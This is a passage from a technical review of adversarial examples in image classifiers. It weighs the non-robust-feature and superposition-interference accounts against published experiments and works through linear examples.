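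The design of the usefulness experiment also works against non-robust features. Suppose the starting image shows a ship and the target image shows a frog. For the non-robust set, Li and colleagues limited the change to an L2 length of 0.5, so the picture, now labelled "frog", still shows a ship. A network that learns to fill in missing patches will learn about ships from this picture. The perturbation contributes at most 0.25 to the squared error over the whole image, or about 0.00008 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, so representing it barely reduces the network's error. The linear probe then has to predict "frog" from a list of numbers that mostly describes a ship.

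Training with the label "frog", by contrast, pushes a network to use the faint frog signal, because the signal helps predict the label. A low score from a network trained without labels therefore shows that the network didn't learn to use this signal, not that the signal is missing from real photographs of frogs.

Li and colleagues put no limit on the size of the changes in the robust set, and the resulting images visibly resemble their labels. Comparing 0.791 with 0.307 thus partly compares large, visible changes with tiny ones. Building a robust set with the same limit of 0.5 could remove this difference in size, although a robust network by design responds little to changes that small.

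An appendix to the paper partly answers this objection. Li and colleagues built non-robust sets from self-supervised networks, starting from random noise, so there was no ship in the picture to compete with the signal. They then trained new networks on each set and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Source of the features | New network: labels | New network: contrastive | New network: masked modelling | New network: diffusion |
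|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 18.71% | 60.02% | 10.09% | 13.66% |
| Masked-modelling network | 12.02% | 21.65% | 22.19% | 15.47% |
| Diffusion model | 14.07% | 14.11% | 18.07% | 31.08% |

Each source's features worked best for a new network trained with the same objective, though on the masked modelling features the lead over contrastive learning was negligible. A network trained with labels on the contrastive features scored only 18.71%, and visible content cannot explain the low score. Fragile features therefore seem to be specific to the objective.

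The same table is evidence against calling non-robust features unreal. The contrastive network was trained without labels, yet its non-robust features let another contrastive network, with a linear probe, reach 60.02% accuracy on clean images. If these features were merely tricks for naming classes, we would have no reason to expect so much information about the classes in a network that had never learned to name them. A more natural reading is that photographs contain many faint patterns related to their content, and that each training objective leads a network to use a different selection of them.

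None of this directly addresses whether perturbations can predict the labels of clean images, and Li and colleagues' own results from networks trained with labels confirm that they can.

### Superficial correlations

In a 2019 comment on Ilyas and colleagues' paper, Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks argued that non-robust features are an example of a known problem. Researchers who study how models cope with new kinds of data already accepted that models fail because they rely on superficial correlations in the training data. On this view, an adversarial attack is the worst case of a change in the data. Gilmer and Hendrycks expect models to exploit these correlations because they are real and predict labels, and to fail when the correlations change.

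They cite an experiment in which researchers trained and tested networks on photographs filtered to keep only the finest detail. The filtered images look plain grey to a person, but the networks still reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. This supports the idea that photographs contain predictive patterns that people cannot see, without relying on adversarial perturbations or a victim model to find them.

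Gilmer and Hendrycks also deny that adversarial training makes models generally robust. It helps against changes to fine and medium detail but hurts against some broader changes. For example, it reduced accuracy on images with added fog from 85.7% to 55.3%. They think adversarially trained models are biased towards a different set of superficial statistics. In their response, Ilyas and colleagues agree that models should withstand many more kinds of change. They add that most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a flaw that better models would not have, whereas it may also come from useful features.

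Newer results on medical images are more favourable to adversarial training. On OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans, Mouton and colleagues found that it lowered balanced accuracy on clean images from 82.90% to 72.60%, but raised average accuracy on degraded images from 27.72% to 60.90%. This average rose on four of their five datasets. Because it covers many kinds of degradation, accuracy could still fall sharply on one kind, such as fog. Mouton and colleagues note that training ordinary networks on degraded images might have narrowed the gap.

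Superficial correlations can mislead a model even when nobody alters the image. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. Only the ordinary network classified 5,002 of them correctly, and only the adversarially trained one classified another 2,140 correctly. They attribute the ordinary network's errors on those 2,140 to fragile cues that point to the wrong class. When they filtered out fine detail, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of the 2,140 correctly.

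Some of this recovery would have happened anyway. The ordinary network is wrong on the whole group by definition, so no change to the images could make it do worse. Many of the images also seem to be borderline cases. When Zhang and colleagues cropped 2% from the edges of every photograph, 738 images left the group and 873 others joined it. Either way, the result is compatible with the feature account, because usefulness is an average over the data. A feature can point to the wrong label on one image in twenty and still predict labels well overall.

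### Do robust datasets give robustness?

Li and colleagues also challenge the experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on a dataset built from a robust model and found it partly robust. If robust features are enough for robustness, the network should remain partly robust under better attacks.

PGD can fail even when a network isn't robust. If the loss around an image is nearly flat or very jagged, the gradient gives the attacker no useful direction for finding a damaging perturbation nearby. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, guards against this by combining four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and use different losses. Another looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and the last tries random changes to square patches without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified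 only if the network gets it right under all four.

Mouton and colleagues' adversarially trained networks kept between 57% and 74% balanced accuracy under AutoAttack with ε = 4/255, while their other networks kept almost none.

Networks trained on robust datasets showed little robustness in Li and colleagues' main results, especially under AutoAttack. With ordinary training on such a dataset, a network had 15.71% accuracy under 1,000-step PGD with an L2 limit of 0.5, but 3.65% under AutoAttack. With an L-infinity limit of 4/255, the figures were 6.36% and 0.54%. A dataset built from a different robust network gave 17.63% and 3.52% under the same L-infinity limit. Li and colleagues conclude that the robustness reported in 2019 may have been an artefact of unreliable attacks.

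Their own appendix makes this conclusion doubtful. There they trained networks on the robust dataset with different kinds of data augmentation, meaning random changes to the training images, and tested them all with AutoAttack:

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, L2 | AutoAttack, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.82% | 8.24% | 4.27% |
| Flips | 79.77% | 14.23% | 8.45% |
| Crops | 80.27% | 18.83% | 12.47% |
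| Flips and crops | 81.79% | 19.49% | 12.37% |
| Flips, crops and colour changes | 82.51% | 20.76% | 12.76% |

The settings otherwise follow the main experiments, so the L2 limit should again be 0.5. At that limit, Ilyas and colleagues reported 21.85% under PGD, only slightly more than the 20.76% here under a much stronger attack. The networks differ, so the close match may be partly luck, but it suggests that most of the 2019 figure reflected real robustness. It is unclear why even the network without augmentation did better than the 3.65% in the main results.

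Self-supervised networks trained on the robust dataset were about as vulnerable to attack as those trained on the original photographs. Under AutoAttack with ε = 4/255, accuracy was 0.23% for contrastive learning, 2.73% for masked modelling and 2.54% for diffusion. Li and colleagues infer that fragility does not come from the data alone and that robustness also requires changes to the model or its training.

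Crawford and colleagues repeated the robust-dataset experiment in January 2026. They used targeted 100-step PGD, so their results do not depend on AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ε = 3/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial, original CIFAR-10 | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
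| Ordinary, non-robust dataset | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

At 8/255, ordinary training on the robust dataset gave 2.0% accuracy, no better than on the non-robust dataset, while adversarial training gave 61.6%. At 3/255, ordinary training gave 42.2% on the robust dataset and 3.7% on the original images. The robust dataset therefore gives some protection against very small perturbations and almost none at the usual benchmark size. The smaller limit is closer to the 2019 test, since changing every colour value by three levels gives an L2 length of about 0.65, against the limit of 0.5 used there. The robust dataset did slightly better on the house numbers of SVHN, with 12.7% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 4.0% for ordinary training on the original images and 63.2% for adversarial training.

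Crawford and colleagues first considered whether bugs, in Nakkiran's sense of errors peculiar to one network, could explain the gap at 8/255. Robust features might stop an attacker from exploiting fragile ones but still leave the network open to bugs. However, only 9.6% of the successful attacks at 8/255 scored below 0.10 on their ensemble metric. The rest clearly changed the outputs of other networks trained on the same robust dataset, so the attacks were mostly exploiting something these networks shared.

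They conclude that non-robust features remain in the robust dataset. As a further check, they built a new dataset from the network trained on the robust one. Images built from an adversarially trained network look like their labels, but the new images looked mostly like the random images they had started from, as images built from an ordinary network do. The network had apparently gone back to relying on non-robust features.

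This could happen because robust features may be made up of many fragile ones. A picture with clearly visible ears also contains fine patterns that go with ears, and a network may learn those instead. On this account, choosing the training images isn't enough to make a network use robust features, because the features it uses also depend on how it processes the images.

The explanation is plausible, but the metric can't fully confirm it. All the networks in the comparison learned from the same altered images, and the 1,000 gradient steps used to make those images may have left artifacts in them. Networks that relied on these artifacts would share a weakness unrelated to real photographs. One could test whether perturbations built on these networks also fool networks trained on the original CIFAR-10. If they do, the shared patterns probably come from the photographs.

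Crawford and colleagues explicitly reject Li and colleagues' view that the gap shows robust features are not enough for robustness. They argue that the dataset never isolated robust features, so the experiment cannot show whether those features would be enough. The same objection weakens Ilyas and colleagues' original argument from the robust dataset. It does not affect the relabelling test, which requires only that the perturbations contain a useful signal, whatever else is in the images.

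## The interference account: features sharing too few dimensions

A network may need to represent far more patterns than a layer has dimensions. If it stores them in overlapping directions, changing some patterns also changes its readings of others. An attacker can then weaken the network's response to an ear in an image without altering the ear, by adding small amounts of other patterns. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers, proposed this as a cause of adversarial examples in 2022, and most of the experiments date from 2025 and 2026.

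### Superposition and interference

A layer turns an image into a list of numbers, its activations, which one can treat as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. On a common hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in this space, and the activations h are a sum of those directions:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. A "feature" in this literature is anything the network represents, such as fur or a curved edge, so it need not predict a label as Ilyas and colleagues' useful features do. To read feature j, the network takes the dot product of h with vⱼ:

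vⱼ·h = aⱼ + (the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ) over all the other features i)

If all the directions are at right angles, the second part is zero and the reading is exact. But a space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 such directions. ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers, so its class directions can't all be at right angles. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and the second part of the formula is called interference. Superposition works as long as features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most images, because only a few terms in the sum are then nonzero for any one image.

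The smallest interesting case has three features in a plane, with unit directions v₁, v₂ and v₃ that are 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two is −1/2. If only feature 2 is present, at strength 1, the reading for feature 1 is −1/2. A ReLU unit replaces this with zero, which removes the error. If feature 1 is present and an attacker raises features 2 and 3 by δ each, the reading for feature 1 changes by −δ/2 − δ/2 = −δ, although feature 1 has not changed. Since v₂ + v₃ = −v₁, raising both features moves the activations to the same point as lowering feature 1 by δ, so no later layer can distinguish the two cases.

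The more features an attacker can change, the less each one needs to change. Suppose a layer with 400 dimensions stores 1,001 features, and each of the other 1,000 overlaps with feature 1 by +0.05 or −0.05, about what random directions would give. An ordinary image with ten other features at strength 1 typically shifts the reading for feature 1 by about 0.16. If an attacker picks 500 features with negative overlap and raises each by 0.04, the reading falls by 500 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 1, which cancels feature 1 at strength 1. Small changes add up as they do in the linear account, with overlaps between stored features in place of weights.

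### Experiments on toy networks

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed this idea in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to compress invented features x into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where each column of W is one feature's direction and WᵀW contains the overlaps between these directions. They limited attacks to a tenth of the average input's length. As superposition formed, vulnerability to these attacks rose more than threefold, closely tracking the number of features stored per dimension.

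Elhage and colleagues point out that this weakness may persist even with unlimited training data, because packing sparse features together is the best the network can do. This makes it different from the errors in Nakkiran's black and white squares, which come from overfitting. Elhage and colleagues were "hesitant to speculate" about how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

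In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained 30 toy networks, each with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions, and varied the share of features present in an input from 100% down to 10%. Networks trained on sparser inputs stored more features per dimension and were more vulnerable to a one-step gradient attack. However, vulnerability dipped where the networks arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

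This intervention was on the data. Changing the sparsity also changed the inputs used to test the attack, so superposition was not the only thing that varied. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should make attacks harder, which would mean they underestimated the effect.

They also tested the reverse direction by training the same networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. The networks became more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair of toy networks compared in detail, the mean interference between different features was about twice as high in the non-robust network as in the robust one. But adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as the number.

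These toy networks reconstruct their inputs instead of classifying them. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (first released in October 2025 as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) designed a classification task. Each of k classes has its own inputs, which count as evidence for it, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network compresses all the inputs into m dimensions and then computes a score for each class. Because the correct answer can be recomputed after an attack, they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer and left the correct one the same.

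They prove that the best perturbation of a given L2 length for moving an input from class s towards class t is proportional to

Wₑᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

where Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input and wₜ and wₛ are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. In the trained toy networks, this means that the evidence for any class i changes in proportion to wᵢ·(wₜ − wₛ), its overlap with the direction of the attack. Perturbations found by PGD matched the formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0.

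The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The network is linear, so the formula is the gradient of the gap between the two scores, and a gradient attack would follow it even if no directions overlapped. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also notes that the formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

Changing the amount of packing gives better evidence. The table shows accuracy under attack with an L2 limit of 0.2:

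| Size of the compressed layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, they learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. The accuracies in this case are still below 100%, presumably because they include ordinary mistakes and inputs whose correct answer changed. In another test, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to the rest. Attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs.

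They also suggest that attacks transfer between networks that arrange the classes in similar ways. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starting weights packed the classes in different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs occurred together in pairs, 33% transferred. With a stronger pattern, in which neighbouring classes tended to be active together, every network learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

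The 5% result complicates Ilyas and colleagues' explanation that perturbations transfer because models learn the same features. All the networks did the same task with the same evidence and were more than 95% accurate, but their perturbations hardly transferred because the networks stored the evidence differently. These perturbations would count as bugs by Nakkiran's test, even though the data had no wrong labels. At least in this toy setting, perturbations transfer only if the networks arrange their shared features in the same way.

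### Evidence from trained image models

Nobody knows in advance which features a real network stores, or how to change its superposition without changing anything else, so Gorton and Lewis intervened only on robustness. They took four ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, one ordinary and three adversarially trained with L2 limits of 1, 3 and 5, and trained sparse autoencoders on their activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and is trained to reconstruct each set of activations from a few of them.

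The autoencoder rebuilt activations more accurately for more robust ResNets, using the same number of directions. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can think of no other explanation. But robust networks may respond to fewer fine details, which could make their activations easier to rebuild regardless of how the features overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also says that untested confounds limit what this measure shows about the number of features or their interference.

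Gorton and Lewis also expected attacked images to activate more dictionary directions than clean images do, since an attacker who exploits interference has to disturb many features at once. In the last stage of the ResNet, PGD raised the average number of active directions from 126 to 351, but FGSM raised it only to 128. In the first layer, FGSM raised the average from 36 to 46, and PGD raised it to 40. The comparison has no random-noise control, so some of the increase could be a response to any unfamiliar input. The small FGSM increase in the last stage gives little support to the idea that one-step attacks exploit interference deep in the network.

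Stevinson and colleagues did change something inside image models. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores of a vision transformer and varied its width. For each successful attack, they measured how far the perturbation pushed the score of every class, and compared this with the pattern predicted from the overlaps between class directions. They left out the source and target classes, which would have made the match look better than it was. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the results were:

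| Width of the layer | Average overlap of class directions | Correlation with the predicted pattern | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlations show that the overlaps between classes affect how an attack changes the scores of other classes. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". Geometry explains part of this. With a layer of width 2, all ten scores depend on just two numbers, so raising one score has to move the others in nearly fixed proportions, whatever makes the network vulnerable.

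The last column counts against any claim that this overlap is the main cause of the vulnerability. Widening the layer cut the average overlap by a factor of five, but accuracy under attack rose by only about two percentage points, and fell from 20% to 15% as a share of clean accuracy. Stevinson and colleagues use the flat column to argue that lost capacity does not explain the vulnerability, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images did fall along with clean accuracy. But the column also suggests that removing overlap between the classes leaves most of the vulnerability in place. Interference among unlabelled features in earlier layers, which this experiment did not measure, could still be responsible. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, and say it may be secondary in networks with capacity to spare.

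Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested whether adversarial training always reduces superposition. They too used sparse autoencoders, but counted "effective features", which depend on how evenly the network uses the dictionary's directions. A network that uses 50 directions equally has 50 effective features, while one that occasionally uses hundreds but relies mostly on a few has far fewer.

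Adversarial training increased the number of features in small networks that distinguished two classes of MNIST digits or clothing pictures, at most doubling it. With ten classes, the number often fell, by as much as 60%. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and grew up to fourfold in the deep ones, and wider networks gained more. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network becomes robust by adding features if it has spare capacity, and otherwise has to drop some.

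This contradicts the simple prediction that robust networks always store fewer features. Interference could still be a cause, because a count of effective features does not measure how much their directions overlap. A robust network could hold more features in a less harmful arrangement, which would fit Gorton and Lewis's finding that arrangement matters in toy networks.

### Attacks without evidence for the target class

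The feature account says that a perturbation towards "dog" contains some of what distinguishes real dogs. If interference is at work, the perturbation can consist largely of other things. Six classes in a plane, one of the sizes that Stevinson and colleagues tested, make this concrete. Suppose that the class directions are 60 degrees apart, in order around a circle, and that an input contains one unit of evidence for class 1. Their formula gives this perturbation for an attack towards class 2:

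| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 | Class 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Score before | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score after | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.1 |

The network now classifies the input as class 2, although the input still has nine times as much evidence for class 1. The perturbation also adds twice as much evidence for class 3 as for class 2. All of this evidence would help to classify clean inputs, but most of it is for classes other than class 2.

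*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) combines the two accounts. Elimadi argues that ordinary training makes a network store non-robust features along with robust ones, which crowds the available dimensions. On this account, adversarial training makes the non-robust features a liability, so the network drops them and has fewer features to pack. If this is right, non-robust features harm a network both because an attacker can alter them directly and because they interfere with the features the network should rely on.

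To check this, Elimadi used Gorton and Lewis's toy design and decided in advance which of the 100 features would be "robust" and which "non-robust". The values of the 30 robust features were multiplied by 6, and those of the 70 non-robust features by 0.2. At each of four sparsity levels, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. At the two highest levels, the ordinary network kept all 100, so adversarial training must have caused the loss there. The 30 remaining features still had to share 20 dimensions, so superposition was reduced but not eliminated.

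The exact match is less surprising given the sizes of the attack and the features. The attack's L2 limit was a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4 for this data, depending on the sparsity. That is over four times the largest value a non-robust feature could take, but less than a quarter of the maximum for a robust one. The experiment therefore shows that adversarial training discards features too weak to survive the attack. It cannot show that these are the features Ilyas and colleagues meant, because a network that reconstructs its input has no labels to predict. Elimadi acknowledges that the design is only an approximation.

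Elimadi also reports that the dropped features had more harmful interference than the retained ones. But a feature counts as dropped when its column in W has shrunk almost to zero, and Elimadi rescaled the columns before comparing them, so the figures for dropped features describe only the directions of near-zero columns. The result is also limited because Elimadi chose the range of sparsity levels in which adversarially trained networks consistently dropped more features. Nobody has tested the whole chain in an image model, and Bereska and colleagues' finding that effective features increased in deep layers suggests the chain does not hold everywhere.

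### What interference predicts for the relabelling test

None of these superposition studies included the relabelling test, but Gorton and Lewis propose that it succeeds because perturbations contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". This would explain why a new network finds something useful in the perturbations, but not why it connects the useful parts with the correct classes.

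If fixed targets move each class to the next in the six-class example, the inputs labelled "class 2" contain a lot of evidence for class 1, a little for class 3 and even less for class 2. A new network with enough dimensions to keep the classes apart would learn the wrong associations from both the original content and the perturbation, and would rarely classify a clean input correctly. With random targets it should do well, because the irrelevant parts of the perturbations largely cancel across different starting classes, leaving evidence for the target class as the strongest signal.

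Ilyas and colleagues' network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 with fixed targets, so the victim model they used cannot have had such severe crowding. There is also no reason to expect it, since an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has hundreds of dimensions in which to separate ten classes. When the class directions barely overlap, the same formula gives the target class by far the largest increase in evidence. The interference account then predicts success, as the feature account does, so the existing results can't distinguish between them.

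One could test the interference account using networks with a narrow last layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 with last layers of width 2 and width 10. The width-2 networks reached 94.5% clean accuracy with an average class overlap of 0.60, and the width-10 networks reached 97.2% with an overlap of 0.12. Each could serve as the victim model in a fixed-target relabelling test, with the same kind of ordinary network trained on each resulting set of images. If interference determines what perturbations contain, the network trained on images from the width-2 model should be much less accurate on clean photographs.

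## What a single gradient-sign step carries

The linear account explains why a small change to an image has a large effect, and the feature account describes what the change consists of, so both can be true of the same perturbation. On a linear model, FGSM copies the signs of the weights into the image. The model learns those signs in training, and they reflect both real differences between the classes and accidents of the training set. For a linear classifier on artificial data, one can calculate how much of an FGSM step comes from each.

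### A linear example with a known answer

Suppose an input x has 10,000 coordinates and a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each coordinate is 0.03·y plus normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noise hides the difference between the classes in any single coordinate, but a classifier that adds up all 10,000 is right 99.9% of the time.

The victim model estimates this difference by averaging y·x over 1,000 training examples. These averages are its weights w, and its prediction is the sign of w·x. Each weight is 0.03 plus an estimation error with a standard deviation of about 0.032, so about 17% of the weights have the wrong sign. On new inputs, the margin y(w·x) averages 9 with a standard deviation of about 4.4, which gives a clean accuracy of about 98%.

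FGSM with ε = 0.06 subtracts 0.06·y·sign(w) from the input. For these weights, ‖w‖₁ is about 358, so the average margin falls by 0.06 × 358 = 21.5, from 9 to −12.5, and accuracy drops to about 0.2%. Each weight is the true difference plus an error. The true differences account for 11.8 of the 21.5 drop, and the errors in the victim's weights account for the other 9.7.

A second victim, trained on 1,000 other examples, has the same true difference in its weights but different errors. The step built on the first victim transfers to the second, but only the part that comes from this shared difference lowers the second victim's average margin. The margin falls by 11.8, from 9 to −2.8, and accuracy falls to about 26%.

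A relabelling test gives 1,000 fresh inputs random labels t, unrelated to their true labels y, and adds 0.06·t·sign(w) to each input. A new learner then averages t·x over these inputs, just as the victims averaged y·x. The original content nearly cancels because it is equally likely to come with either label, leaving roughly 0.06·sign(w) plus noise. The learner classifies about 96% of clean inputs correctly, although half of its training labels were wrong.

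An attacker who knows the true difference can subtract it from the victim's weights and step along sign(w − 0.03), which depends only on the victim's estimation errors. This step lowers the victim's average margin by 15.1 and its accuracy to about 8%. The second victim still gets about 98% right, and a new learner trained on these steps stays near 50% accuracy. The opposite attack moves every coordinate by the same amount along the true difference and harms both victims equally.

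| Direction of the step | Victim | Second victim | New learner, random labels | New learner, every label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No step | 98% | 98% | about 50% | 2% |
| FGSM: sign(w) | 0.2% | 26% | 96% | 69% |
| Estimation errors only: sign(w − 0.03) | 8% | 98% | about 50% | 11% |
| True difference only | 2% | 2% | 99.6% | 98% |

The victim model is wrong on almost every input after any of the three steps, so a successful attack doesn't show which kind of content the attacker added. FGSM does the most damage because it exploits both the signal and the errors.

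In the last column, t is always −y, as in the two-class version of the fixed-target test. The original content is now always paired with the wrong label, so the learner trained on FGSM steps drops from 96% to 69%. The learner trained on the errors alone falls to 11%, far below chance, much as networks trained on Nakkiran's perturbations did.

Random labels can also make a perturbation look more informative than it is. If ε is 0.02, the attack weakens the true difference in each coordinate without reversing it. A learner trained on random labels still reaches 85% accuracy, but one trained with every label wrong scores 10%. Goh looked for this leakage in CIFAR-10.

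The mixture depends on the training set. With ε fixed at 0.06 and the same number of coordinates, the true difference would account for about 8% of the margin lost to FGSM if the victim had trained on 100 examples, and more than 99% if it had trained on 10,000.

### Where the example may mislead

Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, gives a reason not to rely too heavily on such examples. The paper also uses a linear classifier and data of the same form as above, with class averages of +μ and −μ in each coordinate plus normally distributed noise. Hayes shows that adversarial training can produce an accurate classifier on these data however large ε is, even when the attacker moves every training input well into the other class.

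In one dimension, with step size η and a loss that is linear in the margin, a positive weight changes by η(μ − ε) on average, so it shrinks if ε is larger than μ. When the weight is negative, the attack reverses direction and the weight rises by η(μ + ε) on average. The weight then oscillates around zero, but it spends more steps above zero because upward steps are larger than downward ones. With μ = 1 and ε = 1.5, it is positive in five steps out of six. Any positive weight gives the best possible classifier. Hayes trained with ε = 20 and measured 84.06% accuracy on clean data, compared with 84.12% without an attack and a theoretical maximum of 84.13%.

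That figure is partly luck. By the same arithmetic, the weight is positive in a fraction (μ + ε)/2ε of the steps, which is only 52.5% at ε = 20, so a run that stopped slightly earlier or later could have misclassified nearly every example. Hayes also reports that non-linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 do not learn under such large perturbations, and urges caution in drawing conclusions about real datasets from this model.

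The worked example shares some of these special properties. A linear model has the same gradient direction everywhere, so the same pattern, plus or minus sign(w), appears in all 1,000 inputs, and the new learner can average the noise away. A deep network's gradient varies from image to image, which should make its perturbations harder to learn from. Nobody can subtract the true difference between cats and dogs from a network's weights, but Nakkiran's ensemble approximates that subtraction by penalising whatever other networks also respond to.

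### Theories of learning from perturbations

The victim's weights in the example are, by construction, a sum of its training examples. In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki prove that something similar holds for a simple neural network. Their second paper that year, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, extends the result to much weaker conditions. Both results cover two-class problems and networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

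| Assumption | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | Nearly at right angles to one another | Any |
| Network | Leaky ReLU units, no biases, any width | ReLU or leaky ReLU units, biases allowed, very wide |
| Length of training | Infinite | Any |
| Attack | Aimed at the network's linear decision boundary | One step along the network's gradient |
| Size of the perturbation | Shrinks as the training set grows | Any |

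(A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero.)

Under the first set of assumptions the network's decision boundary is linear, and the perturbation towards a label t is

ε · t · Σ λₖyₖxₖ / ‖Σ λₖyₖxₖ‖

where the sums run over the training inputs xₖ with labels yₖ, and the λₖ are positive weights. If a new network trains on inputs with these perturbations and the labels t, its own boundary is the sum of two terms. One comes from the mislabelled inputs themselves. The other is a positive multiple of the victim's decision function. Kumano and colleagues show that with random labels the second term wins for most test inputs as the dataset and the number of dimensions grow. The exceptions are inputs that closely resemble a few training inputs and have little in common with the rest.

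For 50,000 training images of equal length, the condition on right angles requires the cosine similarity between any two to be below 1/150,000. Photographs are far more similar to each other than that, and even random noise in 10,000 dimensions typically has cosine similarities of about 0.01.

The second theory drops that condition but needs very wide networks. In the simplest case, the number of hidden units has to grow with the square of the number of input dimensions, which for CIFAR-10 is about 9.4 million before other factors, although about 100 hidden units were enough in the experiments on Gaussian data. At the widths the theory requires, the weights barely move during training, and the network behaves almost linearly around its random starting point. The perturbation for a given input is again a weighted sum of the training inputs, with more weight on those that resemble it, plus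 a remainder. The remainder stays roughly constant in size, while the weighted sum can grow with longer training and more input dimensions.

Kumano and colleagues then prove that the new network gives the same answer as the victim wherever two functions computed from the data have the same sign and are both clearly different from zero. More input dimensions consistently help the two networks agree, while larger perturbations, more samples and longer training help only up to a point. Learning from perturbed inputs takes more samples than learning from the perturbations alone, because the inputs add noise.

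Kumano and colleagues present both papers as support for the view that perturbations contain class features. The theorems show that the new network copies the victim, which is a slightly different claim. A weighted sum of training inputs contains the peculiarities of those inputs as well as the features shared within each class.

Kumano and colleagues drew 1,000 training inputs of 10,000 coordinates from pure noise and labelled them at random, so there was nothing about the classes to learn. They trained a victim network on these inputs, added perturbations to 10,000 fresh noise inputs and trained a new network on the result. The new network gave the victim's arbitrary labels to 99% of the original 1,000 inputs, which it had never seen. Without the perturbations, it matched about 50% of those labels.

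The errors-only learner in the worked example behaves the same way. It performs at chance on new data but would correctly classify about 99% of the victim's training examples, because the victim's errors came from those examples. The theories thus explain how a new model can learn from perturbations, but whether it generalises to new images depends on whether the victim did.

The researchers acknowledge that the second theory covers only low-level features, meaning the training inputs themselves, while a deep network may respond to more abstract patterns.

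### Relabelling tests on other attacks

Kumano and colleagues also ran the relabelling test on real images with 100-step PGD, using a wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a six-layer convolutional network for MNIST. The few-pixel attack in the table could change at most 150 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 10 for MNIST, but by any amount.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, random targets | CIFAR-10, fixed targets | MNIST, random targets | MNIST, fixed targets |
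|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 92.9% | 38.4% |
| L-infinity | 77.2% | 51.5% | 89.1% | 10.3% |
| Few pixels | 54.9% | 16.8% | 28.4% | 0.71% |

With an L2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the fixed-target result almost matches the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. The L-infinity limit was 0.1, well above the usual 8/255, which may be why that attack did best with fixed targets. On MNIST the gap between random and fixed targets is much wider, so robust features may account for more of the random-target accuracy there.

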